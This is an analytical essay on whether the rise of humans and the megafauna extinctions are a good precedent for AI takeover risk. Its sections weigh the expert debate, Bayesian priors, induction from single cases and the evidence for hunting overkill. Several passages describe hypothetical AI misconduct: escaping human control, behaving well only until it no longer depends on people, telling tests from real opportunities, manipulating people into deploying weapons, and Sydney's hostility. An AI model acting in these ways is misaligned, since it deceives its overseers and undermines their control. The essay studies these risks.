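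If nobody can predict what an AI will want, how can Yudkowsky and Soares be so sure that it will be bad for us? *IABIED Book Review* compares this to a lottery, where a person who has no idea which number will come up can still be confident that their own ticket will lose. The comparison works if, among the aims that training could produce, those compatible with human survival are about as rare as winning tickets. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for this separately, on the grounds that human values are complicated and losing even a few of them could ruin the future. Human evolution doesn't support this claim, because most human desires concern things that helped our ancestors to survive and raise children, which makes them nothing like a random draw from all possible desires.

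### Possible, likely and fatal

People who cite the human case may mean that aims *can* diverge from a training target, that they probably will, or that the divergence would be fatal. The essay *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength* criticizes a strong version of the evolution argument, accepts a weaker one, and objects that people often conflate the two.

One example is enough to show that selecting for a result can produce a being that does not want that result. Natural selection favored humans who reproduced, yet many use contraception. This does not by itself prove that gradient descent can produce the same mismatch, but the CoinRun experiment makes that hard to deny, at least for simple agents.

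A single example is much weaker evidence of how likely divergence is. Other animals have proxies for fitness too, but they could never have understood fitness and chosen to pursue it, so they don't help us estimate how often a mind capable of that choice would make it. Hubinger and colleagues' paper gives better reasons to think divergence is likely. Many objectives fit the same training, and proxies are often easier to pursue than the target. Both points would hold even if humans cared only about their genes. How much they matter in practice depends on the training. A developer who thought of the problem with red doors could paint some of them blue, although nobody can be sure of having thought of every such problem.

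Human motives provide almost no evidence that such a divergence would be fatal. Natural selection is not a being, so it lost nothing when people began to use contraception. AI developers do have something to lose, but showing that they would lose it requires arguing that the system would be powerful enough to overcome them and would have a use for that power. The precedent for that part of the argument is the effect of humans on gorillas.

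Yudkowsky and Soares do argue for these further steps. In their view, some complications in an AI's aims will be hard to detect and fix, and some will appear only after the AI has reflected on its aims or built other AIs. They also think humanity would have no chance in a conflict with a superintelligence. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that nobody yet knows how hard alignment will be, whether a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, or what people will do before one exists. He argues that even a superintelligence that wanted to disempower people might be hindered by tighter security at the laboratories, other AIs monitoring it, and the time it takes to invent new weapons.

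## The argument that AI stands in a different relation to humans

AI developers plan what their systems should be like, and they can test a system and change it if it departs from the plan. Humans evolved without any such plan, and gorillas did not design them. Critics of the human precedent think this difference affects both questions, because people are now the incumbents and also control how the newcomer is developed. Some critics add that AI learns from human writing, lacks the drives that humans evolved, and cannot keep running without human labour.

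### Choosing, testing and correcting

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at about 1%. They compare training an AI with bringing up a child. Parents cannot see or edit what happens in a child's brain, so they set an example, reward and punish, and hope for the best. Belrose and Pope find it striking how well this works, since most people take on the values of their culture and treat others reasonably well. In passages that Steven Byrnes quotes in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), they argue that AI developers have far more control. Developers decide everything the system sees, can calculate which changes to its internal numbers will change its behaviour, and can reset its memory and repeat an experiment exactly.

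Byrnes thinks the comparison overstates how much parents shape their children. He thinks children mostly grow up kind because evolution gave them drives to fit in and care about others, much as it gave them four-chambered hearts. He guesses that the drives behind compassion would take hundreds of lines of code to write down, and says nobody knows what those lines are. If he is right, the decency of most people is evidence of what good innate drives can do, but AI developers cannot count on their systems having such drives.

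The philosopher William MacAskill made a case similar to Belrose and Pope's in a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts human evolution as a way to give a layperson the gist of how training works, but thinks it is a bad guide to how hard alignment will be. He argues that developers are trying to make systems that behave well in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas natural selection was not directed at making beings that would go on maximising fitness in them. Developers can also watch a system in many different situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave. And they can shape a single mind throughout its training, while natural selection could only select among genomes. Pope points out that the animals of one generation together perform many billions of steps of learning, and the results are lost when they die.

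Soares answered Belrose and Pope in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023), after only skimming their essay. He agrees that access to a network's numbers is a reason for hope, but says that researchers are slow to work out what the numbers do. He also expects what they learn to help them build more capable systems before it helps them align any. Pope replied in the comments that Soares had misread the essay's claim, which was that developers can adjust a network very precisely even without knowing how it works inside.

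That reply does not address Soares's other objection, that good behaviour in tests does not establish how an AI will behave once it could overpower people. Someone who successfully trained squirrels to reproduce could not conclude that much cleverer squirrels would never invent birth control. Soares thinks that any theory of how an AI will behave at that point will be a first attempt, and first attempts in science usually fail somewhere. Newton's mechanics passed a great many tests but turned out to be wrong at high energies. Physicists had time to revise it, but AI developers might not survive a comparable mistake. They could try simulating an opportunity for the AI to overpower people, but Soares expects that a capable system would find ways to tell a simulated opportunity from a real one.

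How much this matters depends partly on how suddenly AI improves. In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of the same book, Collier says that most people working on the problem expect future systems to have enough in common with present ones for today's research to be useful. She argues that people will get more than one try if progress is continuous. MacAskill likewise imagines people aligning one generation of AI, then working with it to align the next. Yudkowsky has said that his argument does not depend on sudden progress, and he is partly right, because even with slow progress some system would be the first that could win a conflict with people. But its developers would have studied one only slightly weaker, so they would have to extrapolate much less than Soares's squirrel breeder.

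Belrose and Pope assume that the most powerful AI will learn roughly as language models do, but Byrnes expects it to learn more like a brain, by changing its own connections as it thinks. He worries that tests on such a system would be open to question as soon as it learned anything new, because it would no longer be quite the system that the developers had tested. Belrose and Pope also argue that gradient descent would remove a secret plan to kill people, since it could put the same circuitry to better use. Byrnes replies that people can have a secret desire for years without their brains erasing it. He suspects that brains revise desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so this objection is weaker against AI that learns as language models do.

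He also argues that an easy method of control would not be enough, because some people would not use it. If, for illustration, there is a 95% chance that control is technically easy, and a 10% chance that in that case somebody neglects it and an AI takes over, then the chance of a takeover is at least 9.5%. This is a serious problem for any estimate as low as 1%. It also exposes an ambiguity in the claim that "people" design AI, since the designers are a few thousand employees of competing companies and the incumbents are all of humanity.

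### Learning from human writing

Unlike early humans, who could not have known about inclusive fitness, a language model learns from a huge amount of text in which people describe what they want, admire and regret. Collier argues that this text carries human values and ways of thinking, and that when AI systems have acted against people's interests, their motives have not been very alien. Chatbots that flatter users into dependence do so for the ordinary reason that flattery keeps customers. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of alien behaviour is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to break up a journalist's marriage and flew into a jealous rage when it failed. Jealousy is a familiar human motive. Collier adds that by September 2025 such open hostility was extremely rare in ChatGPT, which then had 700 million weekly users. But she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares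 that methods that worked on 2023 models may not work on much more capable ones.

Belrose and Pope make a stronger claim, that an AI becoming steadily more capable would acquire human values well before it could destroy civilisation by itself. Pope's reason, given in the comments on *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, is that these values are easy to learn and easy to build into decisions. If this is true, the usual picture, in which an AI becomes powerful before it learns to care about people, has the order wrong.

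Soares replies that an AI can know what people want without caring about it, just as people who understand evolution still use contraception. He also imagines developers training an AI on a record of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it thinks just as he did. Von Neumann was good at noticing facts about his situation. An AI with the same habits of thought but different motives might reach different conclusions. It might notice that it is not human, that strange beings are trying to use it, and that it should work out what it really wants before helping them.

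The distinction between knowing and caring is clearest in a mind that keeps its beliefs separate from its desires. Byrnes says that brains do this but that language models may not, at least not straightforwardly. A model trained only to predict text imitates human writing automatically, by writing the word it predicts will come next, whereas people imitate each other because they want to. Soares's example is therefore less convincing for a model that mainly predicts text than for one trained at length to complete tasks, since that training could give it aims that the text did not.

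Human values are also less reassuring than people in this debate sometimes assume, because humans were the newcomer in the original case. An AI that acquired a representative sample of human motives would have some concern for weaker beings, but it would also have the habits of a species that cuts down forests when it wants timber. People would need it to take the attitude toward them that humans at their best take toward each other, which is only part of what human writing records.

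### The drive to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the psychologist Steven Pinker argue that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. Humans descend from social apes, among whom high rank could bring food and mates, so evolution could favor a desire for rank. Intelligence helps a being reach its goals but doesn't determine what those goals are. A machine that never had to compete for mates could therefore be extremely intelligent without wanting to dominate anyone.

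Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers take a similar view in *The Illusion of AI's Existential Risk* (2023). They suspect that people see evolution as a war between species partly because we are primates. Biologists usually use "dominance" for a relationship between members of the same species, and natural selection often leads different species to cooperate. MacAskill adds that natural selection strongly favored the desire to replicate and gain power, while developers can train AI systems not to have that desire.

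All this is a good answer to Altman's prediction that two species that both want to be on top will fight, but a poor answer to the argument from indifference. Richards and colleagues mention that plants diversified rapidly in the Late Devonian, roughly 370 million years ago, and that the resulting changes to the atmosphere may have helped cause a mass extinction that destroyed three-quarters of all species. They use this case to show that the more intelligent species does not always win, but it also suggests that organisms can do great harm to other species without wanting anything.

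Another reply is Russell's point that control is useful for almost any aim. Byrnes states the conditions more carefully. He imagines an AI that wants something the way a person wants to get out of debt, and that will plan, improvise and invent new tools to get it. Even if what it wants has nothing to do with power, he expects the AI to escape human control for good, provided that it is capable enough and the desire is stronger than its habits of obedience.

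Someone would still have to build such an AI, and Byrnes thinks several kinds of people will. Some will want better solar cells or victory in a war and decide that an AI with the same goal is the best way to get it. Others will think it wrong to create minds that exist only to serve, or will trust safeguards that don't work. A few will do it just to see what happens. In each case, human ambition replaces the evolved drive that LeCun and Pinker say machines lack. Their argument is therefore most reassuring about AI that nobody has given a large goal, and how much it reassures overall depends on how many developers are willing to build only that kind.

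### Dependence on people

Richards and colleagues argue against comparing AI with a rival species mainly because people supply AI with everything it runs on. They say that one species drives another to extinction in one of three ways: by competing with it for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the climate or its habitat so much that it cannot survive. They argue that none of these applied to AI in 2023.

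Proponents of this argument say that AI did not compete with people for resources, because people gave it its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. It could not hunt anyone unless governments handed it weapons of mass destruction, a step they say would be dangerous with or without superintelligence. Its effect on the climate was tiny compared with that of construction and transport, and people decided how many data centres to build. A superintelligent AI would presumably see all this and try to preserve humanity, which it would need as much as we need oxygen-producing plants. They expect AI and people to develop a relationship that benefits both.

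They concede that this could change. If machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, power generation and cable-laying, and ran the supply chains that connect them, a superintelligent AI might decide that it no longer needed people. But they think that progress in robotics is far behind progress in software and will probably stay behind, because machines, unlike programs, cannot be copied almost instantly. Full automation would take a long time, and people could intervene at each major step.

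A checkpoint only helps if people are willing to stop there. Automating a mine or a port saves its owner money, and each step looks harmless on its own, so owners are under pressure to continue. An AI that understood its dependence on people would also have a reason to behave well until that dependence ended, so its good behaviour would be hard to interpret. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants or deploying weapons for it. They recommend treating this like email fraud, with public education and software that detects manipulation. These measures are sensible against today's scams, but success against human fraudsters would be little evidence that they would work against a system more persuasive than any human.

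The comparison with plants also supports a narrower conclusion than the one they draw from it. People cannot live without plants, which is a good reason to expect that we will not exterminate them all, but we still clear forests and decide which plants grow where. Similarly, an AI that needed human technicians would have a reason to keep some people alive and working, but not necessarily to keep all eight billion alive or to leave people in charge. Dependence is therefore better protection against extinction than against disempowerment, and it would last only as long as people remained the cheapest or only way to get the work done.

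### AIs as descendants

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the economist Robin Hanson think of future AIs as humanity's descendants. AIs would inherit human language, science and perhaps some human values, whereas humans inherited nothing from gorillas, which are a separate branch of the ape family. On this view, humans should be compared to parents rather than gorillas, because parents expect their children to outlive them and to make decisions they would not have made themselves.

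Few people mourn the early *Homo* populations that gave rise to us as they mourn the mammoth, because something of those populations continues in us. If AIs are our descendants in a sense that matters, a future they control might be a continuation of humanity's own. Someone who accepts this could agree with every step of Ngo's argument except the claim that the outcome would be undesirable.

Calling AI humanity's child does not change the forecast of who would be in control or what would happen to the people alive at the time, because the label does not make a machine kinder to them. Human children are usually fond of their parents, partly because of evolved drives and a long upbringing, and Soares and Pope disagree about whether AI will have anything similar. If AIs did acquire human values, that would be a reason to predict better treatment, whether or not people called them children.

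The idea could still affect events through the people who believe it. Byrnes's list of people likely to build uncontrolled AI includes a small number who want it to be as capable and independent as possible, even if humans go extinct, because they see it as the next step of evolution. Most people who think of AIs as descendants need not want this, but a developer who would be content for machines to replace humans has one less reason to keep them under control.

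## How much can be inferred from one case

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* points out that car insurers have records of many similar drivers, while forecasters of an AI catastrophe have no comparable records. An insurer with only one driver would have almost nothing to go on, and the rise of human intelligence is also a single case. A sceptic can conclude that it shows almost nothing about AI, and would be nearly right if counting cases were the only way to learn from them.

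### One bad outcome

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, his *rule of succession* gives the probability that it will happen in the next trial as:

(*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability that an outcome will occur on the next trial as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* is the number of times it has occurred in *n* trials. If the rise of humans counts as one trial that went badly for the incumbents, *s* and *n* are both 1, and the rule gives a probability of 2/3 that the next newcomer's rise will also go badly for the incumbents. With no trials, the rule gives 1/2.

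The rule assumes a *uniform prior*, which means treating every value of the unknown chance *p* of a bad outcome, from 0 to 1, as equally likely before seeing the evidence. A bad outcome is more likely if *p* is high, so seeing one shifts belief towards high values. The probability density becomes 2*p*, which gives *p* an average of 2/3, and the probability that the true chance lies below any value *p* is *p*². The middle 95% of the distribution therefore runs from √0.025 to √0.975, or about 16% to 99%, compared with 2.5% to 97.5% before the trial. One case mainly makes very low chances less plausible. Ten bad outcomes in ten trials would raise the bottom of the range to about 72%.

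Even this modest result depends on the prior. One way to express a different prior is as an imaginary record of *a* bad outcomes and *b* harmless ones, to which the real outcomes are added. If *s* of the *n* real outcomes are bad, the estimate becomes (*a* + *s*)/(*a* + *b* + *n*). Laplace's rule sets both *a* and *b* to 1.

| Imaginary bad outcomes | Imaginary harmless outcomes | Estimate before | Estimate after one real bad outcome |
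|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 10 | 10 | 50% | 52% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 18% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% | 2% |

Someone who starts at 1% ends at 2%. Four of the priors start at 50% but end anywhere from 52% to 92%, because they reflect different assumptions about how alike newcomers are. A person whose prior is equivalent to ten imaginary outcomes of each kind is confident that about half of newcomers do harm, so one more case changes the estimate little. If the prior is instead equivalent to a tenth of an outcome of each kind, the person thinks that either nearly all newcomers do harm or nearly all do not, but doesn't know which, so a single case changes the estimate a lot.

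Freitas-Groff has the same difficulty with inventions that once looked threatening, none of which has killed everyone. He uses the prior that starts with half an extinction and half a survival, and gets a chance of extinction between 0.61% and 6.33%, depending on what he counts as an invention. He warns that these figures depend heavily on the prior. After seven harmless inventions, for example, his prior gives 6.25% and Laplace's gives 11%. He also calculates the extinction rate above which a record with no extinctions would be less than 1% likely. His answers range from 5.53% to 48.7%, the highest of which only just rules out a rate of one in two.

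Whether the human trial counts as "bad" also depends on whose point of view is used. A commenter on the forum copy of Freitas-Groff's paper notes that humans helped to wipe out many species without causing any meaningful existential risk, and wonders whether an AI that wiped out humans would cause any either. That could be right if all that matters is whether some capable species, or its successor, has a good future. For people who want to know whether they will survive, the relevant outcome is what happened to the species that humans helped to wipe out, such as mammoths.

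### When one case is enough

A chemist who finds that one sample of bismuth melts at 271°C can safely infer that all bismuth does, but finding that one candle melts at 91°C doesn't justify the same inference about all wax. In *A Material Theory of Induction*, Norton (2003) uses this contrast to restate the philosopher John Stuart Mill's question of why a single instance sometimes settles a general claim, while at other times a great many do not. Mill wrote that anyone who could answer this "has solved the problem of induction".

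The two inferences have the same form, from some samples to all samples, so Norton looks for the difference in the facts. Samples of a chemical element are generally uniform in their physical properties, but "wax" is a name for various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so there is no reason to expect them all to melt at the same temperature. Norton calls a fact that justifies such an inference a *material postulate*. He argues that every sound generalisation rests on one, and that no universal rule can replace it. A rule that allowed generalising only within "uniform" groups would not help, because the chemist would still have to find out which groups are uniform, and in which respects.

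This explains the top row of the table. A chemist who has never melted bismuth doesn't know its melting point but is almost sure that every sample will melt at the same temperature, so one measurement is nearly enough to establish it. Even this kind of inference has exceptions. Norton mentions in a footnote that sulphur comes in several forms with different melting points.

The category "more intelligent newcomer" seems more like wax, which varies in composition, than like a chemical element, whose samples are uniform. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument that intelligence has no single scale is a reason to think that an ape, a company and a language model may have little in common even if all fit the category. It is safer to generalise from the human case to a narrower claim, that when two parties want the same land and one is far better at organising, planning and making weapons, that party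 will usually get it. There is no obvious reason for this to stop being true if the stronger party is a machine. But nothing known about intelligence makes all intelligent beings want the same things, so the human case is better evidence about what an AI could do than about what it would choose to do.

The same test applies to the gap between what natural selection favoured and what humans want. The material postulate here is that rewarding only behaviour does not determine the motive behind it, which also holds for gradient descent when it works from scores for behaviour. One species is therefore enough to make the danger credible, but there is no comparable fact about how often such rewards produce the wrong motive.

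A sceptic can reasonably object to Norton's theory that anyone can assert a material postulate. Chemists established theirs by melting many samples of many elements. Nobody has done anything similar for newcomers, so people who rely on the human case have to support their postulates with other evidence, such as how humans came to control other animals. Norton would accept this, since he advises learning more facts about the subject to reduce the risk in any generalisation.

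People may also feel surer of the human precedent than they should. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) conclude in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that people are more likely to apply rough statistical rules of thumb when it is clear what the sample comes from and how it was drawn, when the role of chance is obvious, or when their culture expects statistical thinking. These conditions all hold for a gambler rolling dice. But most readers learn about the rise of humans as a story in which each step leads to the next, with no sign of a draw and little sign of luck, so they are less likely to remember how small the sample is.

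### Why many lost species are not many cases

One reply to the sceptic is to count the species that were already present instead of the newcomer, humans. Humans have lived alongside thousands of animal species, and the fate of each looks like a separate piece of evidence. A record of 57 megaherbivores, plant-eating land animals of 1,000 kg or more, would be a respectable sample if their outcomes were independent.

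But the outcomes are not independent. All 57 species met the same newcomer, and many of them lived through the same changes of climate. If the conditions that finished off the mammoths were also bad for giant ground sloths, the loss of the sloths adds less than a whole new case. Statisticians measure this with a correlation *r*, which is 0 if the fates are unrelated and 1 if all the species live or die together. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation, then *m* outcomes carry as much information about the average as this number of independent ones:

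*m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

The average of *m* independent outcomes, each with variance *σ*², has variance *σ*²/*m*. A correlation of *r* between the outcomes multiplies that variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, because their errors cancel less. The formula divides *m* by this factor to get the equivalent number of independent outcomes. At *r* = 0.5, the 57 megaherbivores count as 57/29, or about two. They count as between eight and nine at *r* = 0.1, and just over one at *r* = 0.9.

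Adding more species soon provides little new information. As the number of species, *m*, grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so at a correlation of 0.5 a thousand species would count as only about two independent ones. Another newcomer would add far more information than additional species would.

The figure of 0.5 is only an illustration, and researchers cannot measure the real value from the human record. They would have to compare several kinds of newcomer to find out how much the fate of incumbents depends on which one they meet, and the human record covers only one. Because humans reached different continents at different times, the record provides more evidence about what humans do when they arrive somewhere, but much less about what a nonhuman newcomer would do.

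Observing many people does not help answer the second question either. Billions of people like sweet food whether or not it nourishes them, but they all inherited that liking from the same evolutionary history.

### From lost species to a probability for AI

Freitas-Groff tries to look beyond the single case of humans by asking which other animals belong in the same class. He starts with an estimate that 50% of megafauna species died out "shortly after" humans arrived, which he dates from 38,050 to 2,050 BCE. There are eight living species of great ape, counting humans, and as far as he knows the other seven have not driven anything extinct, so he divides by eight and gets 6.25% for the average great ape. Dividing instead by 450, to cover all primate species, gives 0.11%.

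He includes the other apes because leaving them out would mean keeping only the case that turned out badly. He quotes Carlsmith's remark that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. If being more intelligent than neighbouring species were enough to gain such control, chimpanzees should have gained some.

Still, the division makes the estimated risk from AI depend on how zoologists classify apes. If they split one species of gorilla into two, the estimate would fall from 6.25% to 5.6%. A more serious objection is that control over other species may require abilities that only humans reached, such as organising thousands of strangers. If so, chimpanzees never took part in the trial, and counting them as harmless outcomes is like counting people who never learned to drive as safe drivers. On that view the figure stays at 50%. The two sides' estimates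 can therefore differ by a factor of 450 even if they agree on the fossil evidence.

Freitas-Groff also has to convert extinctions that took tens of thousands of years into an estimate for the first fifty years of AI. He gives equal weight to two methods. The first assumes that AI changes the world no faster than a biological species does, and so would cause approximately no extinctions in that time. The second assumes that speed depends on the amount of computation. He compares the computing done by all human brains up to the megafauna extinctions with the computing that AI might do, and concludes that fifty years would be enough for the full effect.

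Freitas-Groff's 50-year range is 0 to 67%, where the top figure is the share of megafauna *genera* that died out. His average of 6.69% is a weighted arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the largest estimates. The weighted geometric mean, which he calculates from odds, gives very small estimates much more influence and is 0.524%, almost thirteen times lower. Without weights, the arithmetic mean of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11% is about 19% and the geometric mean is about 4%. Which mean to use depends on how seriously to take the 0.11% estimate, which comes from dividing by 450.

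These means come from his summary. In the detailed section, he gives 8.24% and 0.907% for the same fifty years. For the newcomer's whole lifetime, he gives 8.91% and 1.19% in one place and 11.0% and 1.94% in another. The mismatches are small compared with the gap between the two kinds of mean, but they are a good reason not to rely on the decimal places.

A bigger problem is that he uses the share of species that died out as the probability that one particular species will. An incumbent could face a 50% risk because every newcomer destroys half of the species it meets, or because half of all newcomers destroy everything and the rest destroy nothing. The human record fits the first pattern much better, since many animals survived. But in that pattern an incumbent's chances depend on what kind of animal it is, so the average is a good guide only for a species picked at random.

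Most adult humans count as megafauna by the usual threshold of about 45 kg, but they are an unusual example. Unlike ground sloths, they live on every continent and have some say in how the newcomer is made. On the other hand, they control most of what an AI might want, so they could be much more of an obstacle to it than a sloth was to a band of hunters. It is also unclear whether megafauna are the right group to start from. Freitas-Groff includes a projection that 15.9% of all mammal species will be extinct within a century, and using it instead would cut the starting figure by about two thirds.

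### The newcomer's descendants ask the question

Everyone who has studied the rise of humans belongs to the species that became dominant. This is an *observation selection effect*, a bias that arises because some outcomes leave nobody to observe them.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, study the effect in a different argument, that engineers should be able to create intelligence because blind evolution did. They imagine that intelligence is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. The inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had produced intelligence. People on Earth would therefore see the same thing whether intelligence was easy to evolve or almost impossible.

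The record of a success can also hide which steps were hard. Shulman and Bostrom borrow an example from Hanson, in which a person has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who opened all five in time. In one such success, the last three locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. We could not tell from those times that the fifth lock normally takes a hundred times as long as the third.

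They propose looking for evidence that observers were not bound to find. Human ancestors had to become intelligent before humans could ask how hard intelligence is to evolve, but octopuses did not. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory and tool use independently, which is evidence that evolution can produce those abilities without extraordinary luck.

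People usually cite the success of humans and the extinction of many incumbent species together, but this method separates them. An intelligent species that died out before spreading would leave nobody to study base rates, so human success is weaker evidence than it looks about how newcomers usually fare. The extinctions are more like the octopuses and count at closer to full weight, because people who had left the mammoths alone could have asked the same question. The separation is imperfect, because studying the question may have required farms and cities, which take land from other animals.

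The size of the correction is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom describe two rules. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption*, observers reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. Under the *Self-Indication Assumption*, they also treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which there are many observers. In their example, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Someone finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. That was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the first rule gives heads a probability of 100/101. Under the second rule, she should have thought tails a hundred times more likely before learning her room number, because she exists. The two effects cancel, leaving even odds.

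The choice between assumptions can matter just as much for newcomers. Some intelligent species might stay at 8 million individuals while others expand to 8 billion. Suppose that on one theory all of them expand, and on another only 1% do. Even on the second theory, about 91% of all individuals would belong to expanding species, because those species are so much larger. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, finding oneself in an expanding species therefore favours the first theory by only 1.1 to 1. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, it favours the first theory by 100 to 1, the same as if someone had picked a species at random and found that it had expanded.

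A selection effect may also explain why there is only one case to study. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans now firmly occupy the niche of dominant tool-user. They also blame humans for the loss of all other hominids, which is disputed. If the first species to reach human-level intelligence usually prevents others from following, most civilisations will find no comparable species alongside them, even where such intelligence evolves easily. The lack of a second case is then poor evidence that such species rarely evolve, because the first may have prevented the others.

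## Whether humans caused the megafauna extinctions

The loss of the mammoths, ground sloths and other large animals is good evidence about how newcomers affect existing species only if humans caused it. Freitas-Groff's starting figure, that half of megafauna species died out "shortly after" humans arrived, gives the order of events but not the cause. Researchers have debated the cause for more than two hundred years and still disagree, though less about some places than others.

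### What died out, and when

*Megafauna* are large animals, usually those above about 45 kg, although some studies use a threshold of 10 kg. *Late Quaternary* here means roughly the last 50,000 years, when most of the extinctions of large land animals happened. In *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024) list 57 species of megaherbivore, of which 11 survived: three elephants, four rhinoceroses, the common hippopotamus, the giraffe and two kinds of wild cattle. The 46 extinct species included mammoths, giant ground sloths, giant armadillos and a giant marsupial.

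Very few small mammals (1 to 9 kg) died out, and plants and sea creatures also lost few species. Earlier extinctions in the past 66 million years were less concentrated among the largest animals.

The losses also came at very different times. Most of those in Australia and New Guinea happened between 60,000 and 40,000 years ago. In the Americas, the losses began 20,000 to 15,000 years ago, and some species survived until 7,000 to 5,000 years ago. Madagascar lost its giant flightless birds about 1,000 years ago, and New Zealand lost its own, the moa, about 600 years ago.

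Our World in Data's *Did humans cause the Quaternary megafauna extinction?* (2022) compares the losses on each continent with estimates of when humans arrived there. It counts genera (groups of closely related species), including those that disappeared from one continent but survived on another.

| Region | Large mammal genera lost | Human arrival (years ago) | Main losses (years ago) |
|---|---|---|---|
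| Africa | 21% | Humans evolved there | Spread over a longer time |
| Eurasia | 35% | 48,000–40,000 (Europe) | 48,000–23,000 and 14,000–10,000 |
| North America | 72% | 20,000–12,000 | 13,500–11,500 |
| South America | 83% | 16,000–8,000 | 12,000–8,000 |
| Australia | 88% | 65,000–44,000 | 50,000–40,000 |

In every row outside Africa, the date range for human arrival overlaps the range for the extinctions. This is consistent with humans having caused them, but the arrival date for Australia is uncertain by at least 21,000 years, and a range that wide would overlap the dates of many other events.

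Surovell (2026), in *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations*, simulated a small group of hunters who arrive in a new land and wipe out a single prey species. Human numbers are lowest just after arrival, so the oldest site archaeologists find is usually much younger than the arrival itself, while their date for the extinction is more accurate. A species could therefore seem to have died out before the people who killed it arrived. This is a fair explanation for a small gap, but it also makes the overkill hypothesis harder to test, because supporters can use it to excuse dates that don't fit.

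### How a few hunters could destroy a species

*Overkill* is the hypothesis that human hunting drove the megafauna extinctions. According to *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research*, most researchers before the 1960s blamed the warming at the end of the last ice age, and they had little evidence that people in North America had lived alongside the animals. Radiocarbon dating then showed that people had arrived before the animals died out. In 1966 Paul Martin proposed that as hunters with specialised weapons spread across the world, they quickly killed off the large animals. In the "blitzkrieg" version, the animals were gone within a few centuries of human arrival, or sooner. A "sitzkrieg" version adds fire, broken-up habitat and disease to the hunting.

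Suppose a herd of 100,000 mammoths would grow by 4% a year if nobody hunted it, and hunters kill 6% of it a year. The herd then shrinks by 2% a year, and after *t* years its size is:

*N*(*t*) = 100,000 × 0.98^*t*

A herd of 100,000 animals that shrinks by 2% a year falls to 100 in about 340 years. Hunters could cause this without intending to. The herd loses about 18% in a decade, which they might put down to bad luck or to the animals having moved elsewhere.

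If the hunters had taken 3% a year, the herd would have kept growing until it ran short of food. Hunting shrinks a herd only if it outpaces breeding, and large animals breed slowly. Rabbits can make up a 6% loss within a season. Hunting could therefore have wiped out the largest animals and spared the small ones, even if people ate both.

In a 2001 simulation, John Alroy applied similar reasoning to many species at once. Svenning and colleagues write that in models of this kind, the known links between body size and breeding are enough for hunting to cause severe losses concentrated among the largest species.

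The herd example assumes that hunters keep taking 6% even as the mammoths become rare. After 200 years fewer than 1,800 are left, and they are hard to find. Hunters who ate only mammoth would starve or leave, and the herd might recover. But hunters who lived mainly on deer and killed any mammoth they met would have no need to stop. They may therefore have been more dangerous to the last mammoths than hunters who ate only mammoth, unless the mammoth hunters could keep moving to places where mammoths were still common.

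### Earlier ice ages, dung and genomes

For about the last million years, ice ages have recurred roughly every 100,000 years. Svenning and colleagues point out that several earlier ones had larger ice sheets or more severe cooling than the latest, and that rapid climate swings were common in them too. Elephants and their relatives lived continuously in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, and disappeared from both only around the end of the last ice age or later.

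Suppose that climate was bound to destroy the large animals in one of the last ten glacial cycles, and that each cycle was equally likely to be the fatal one. The chance that it would be the cycle in which *Homo sapiens* spread across the world would be one in ten. On these assumptions, this timing favours human involvement by about ten to one. The assumptions are disputable, since the ends of the ice ages may have differed in ways that affected the animals, and the animals changed from one cycle to the next.

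According to Our World in Data, ground sloths disappeared from the American mainland about 11,000 to 10,500 years ago but survived in the West Indies until about 4,500 years ago. Both populations experienced the warming at the end of the ice age, but people reached the islands later, around the time the sloths there died out. An island's climate can differ from a continent's, but it is hard to see why the warming would have taken another six thousand years to kill the island sloths.

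Certain fungi grow on the dung of large plant-eaters, and their spores wash into lakes, so a layer of lake mud with few spores suggests that few of these animals lived nearby. In eastern North America the spores decline about 14,000 to 13,000 years ago, before the *Younger Dryas*, a cold spell that lasted from about 12,900 to 11,700 years ago. At one site in Australia they decline about 41,000 years ago, when the climate was not changing much. The evidence from other sites is less clear. In southeastern Brazil and at one of two sites in the Peruvian Andes, the decline overlaps with a change to wetter conditions.

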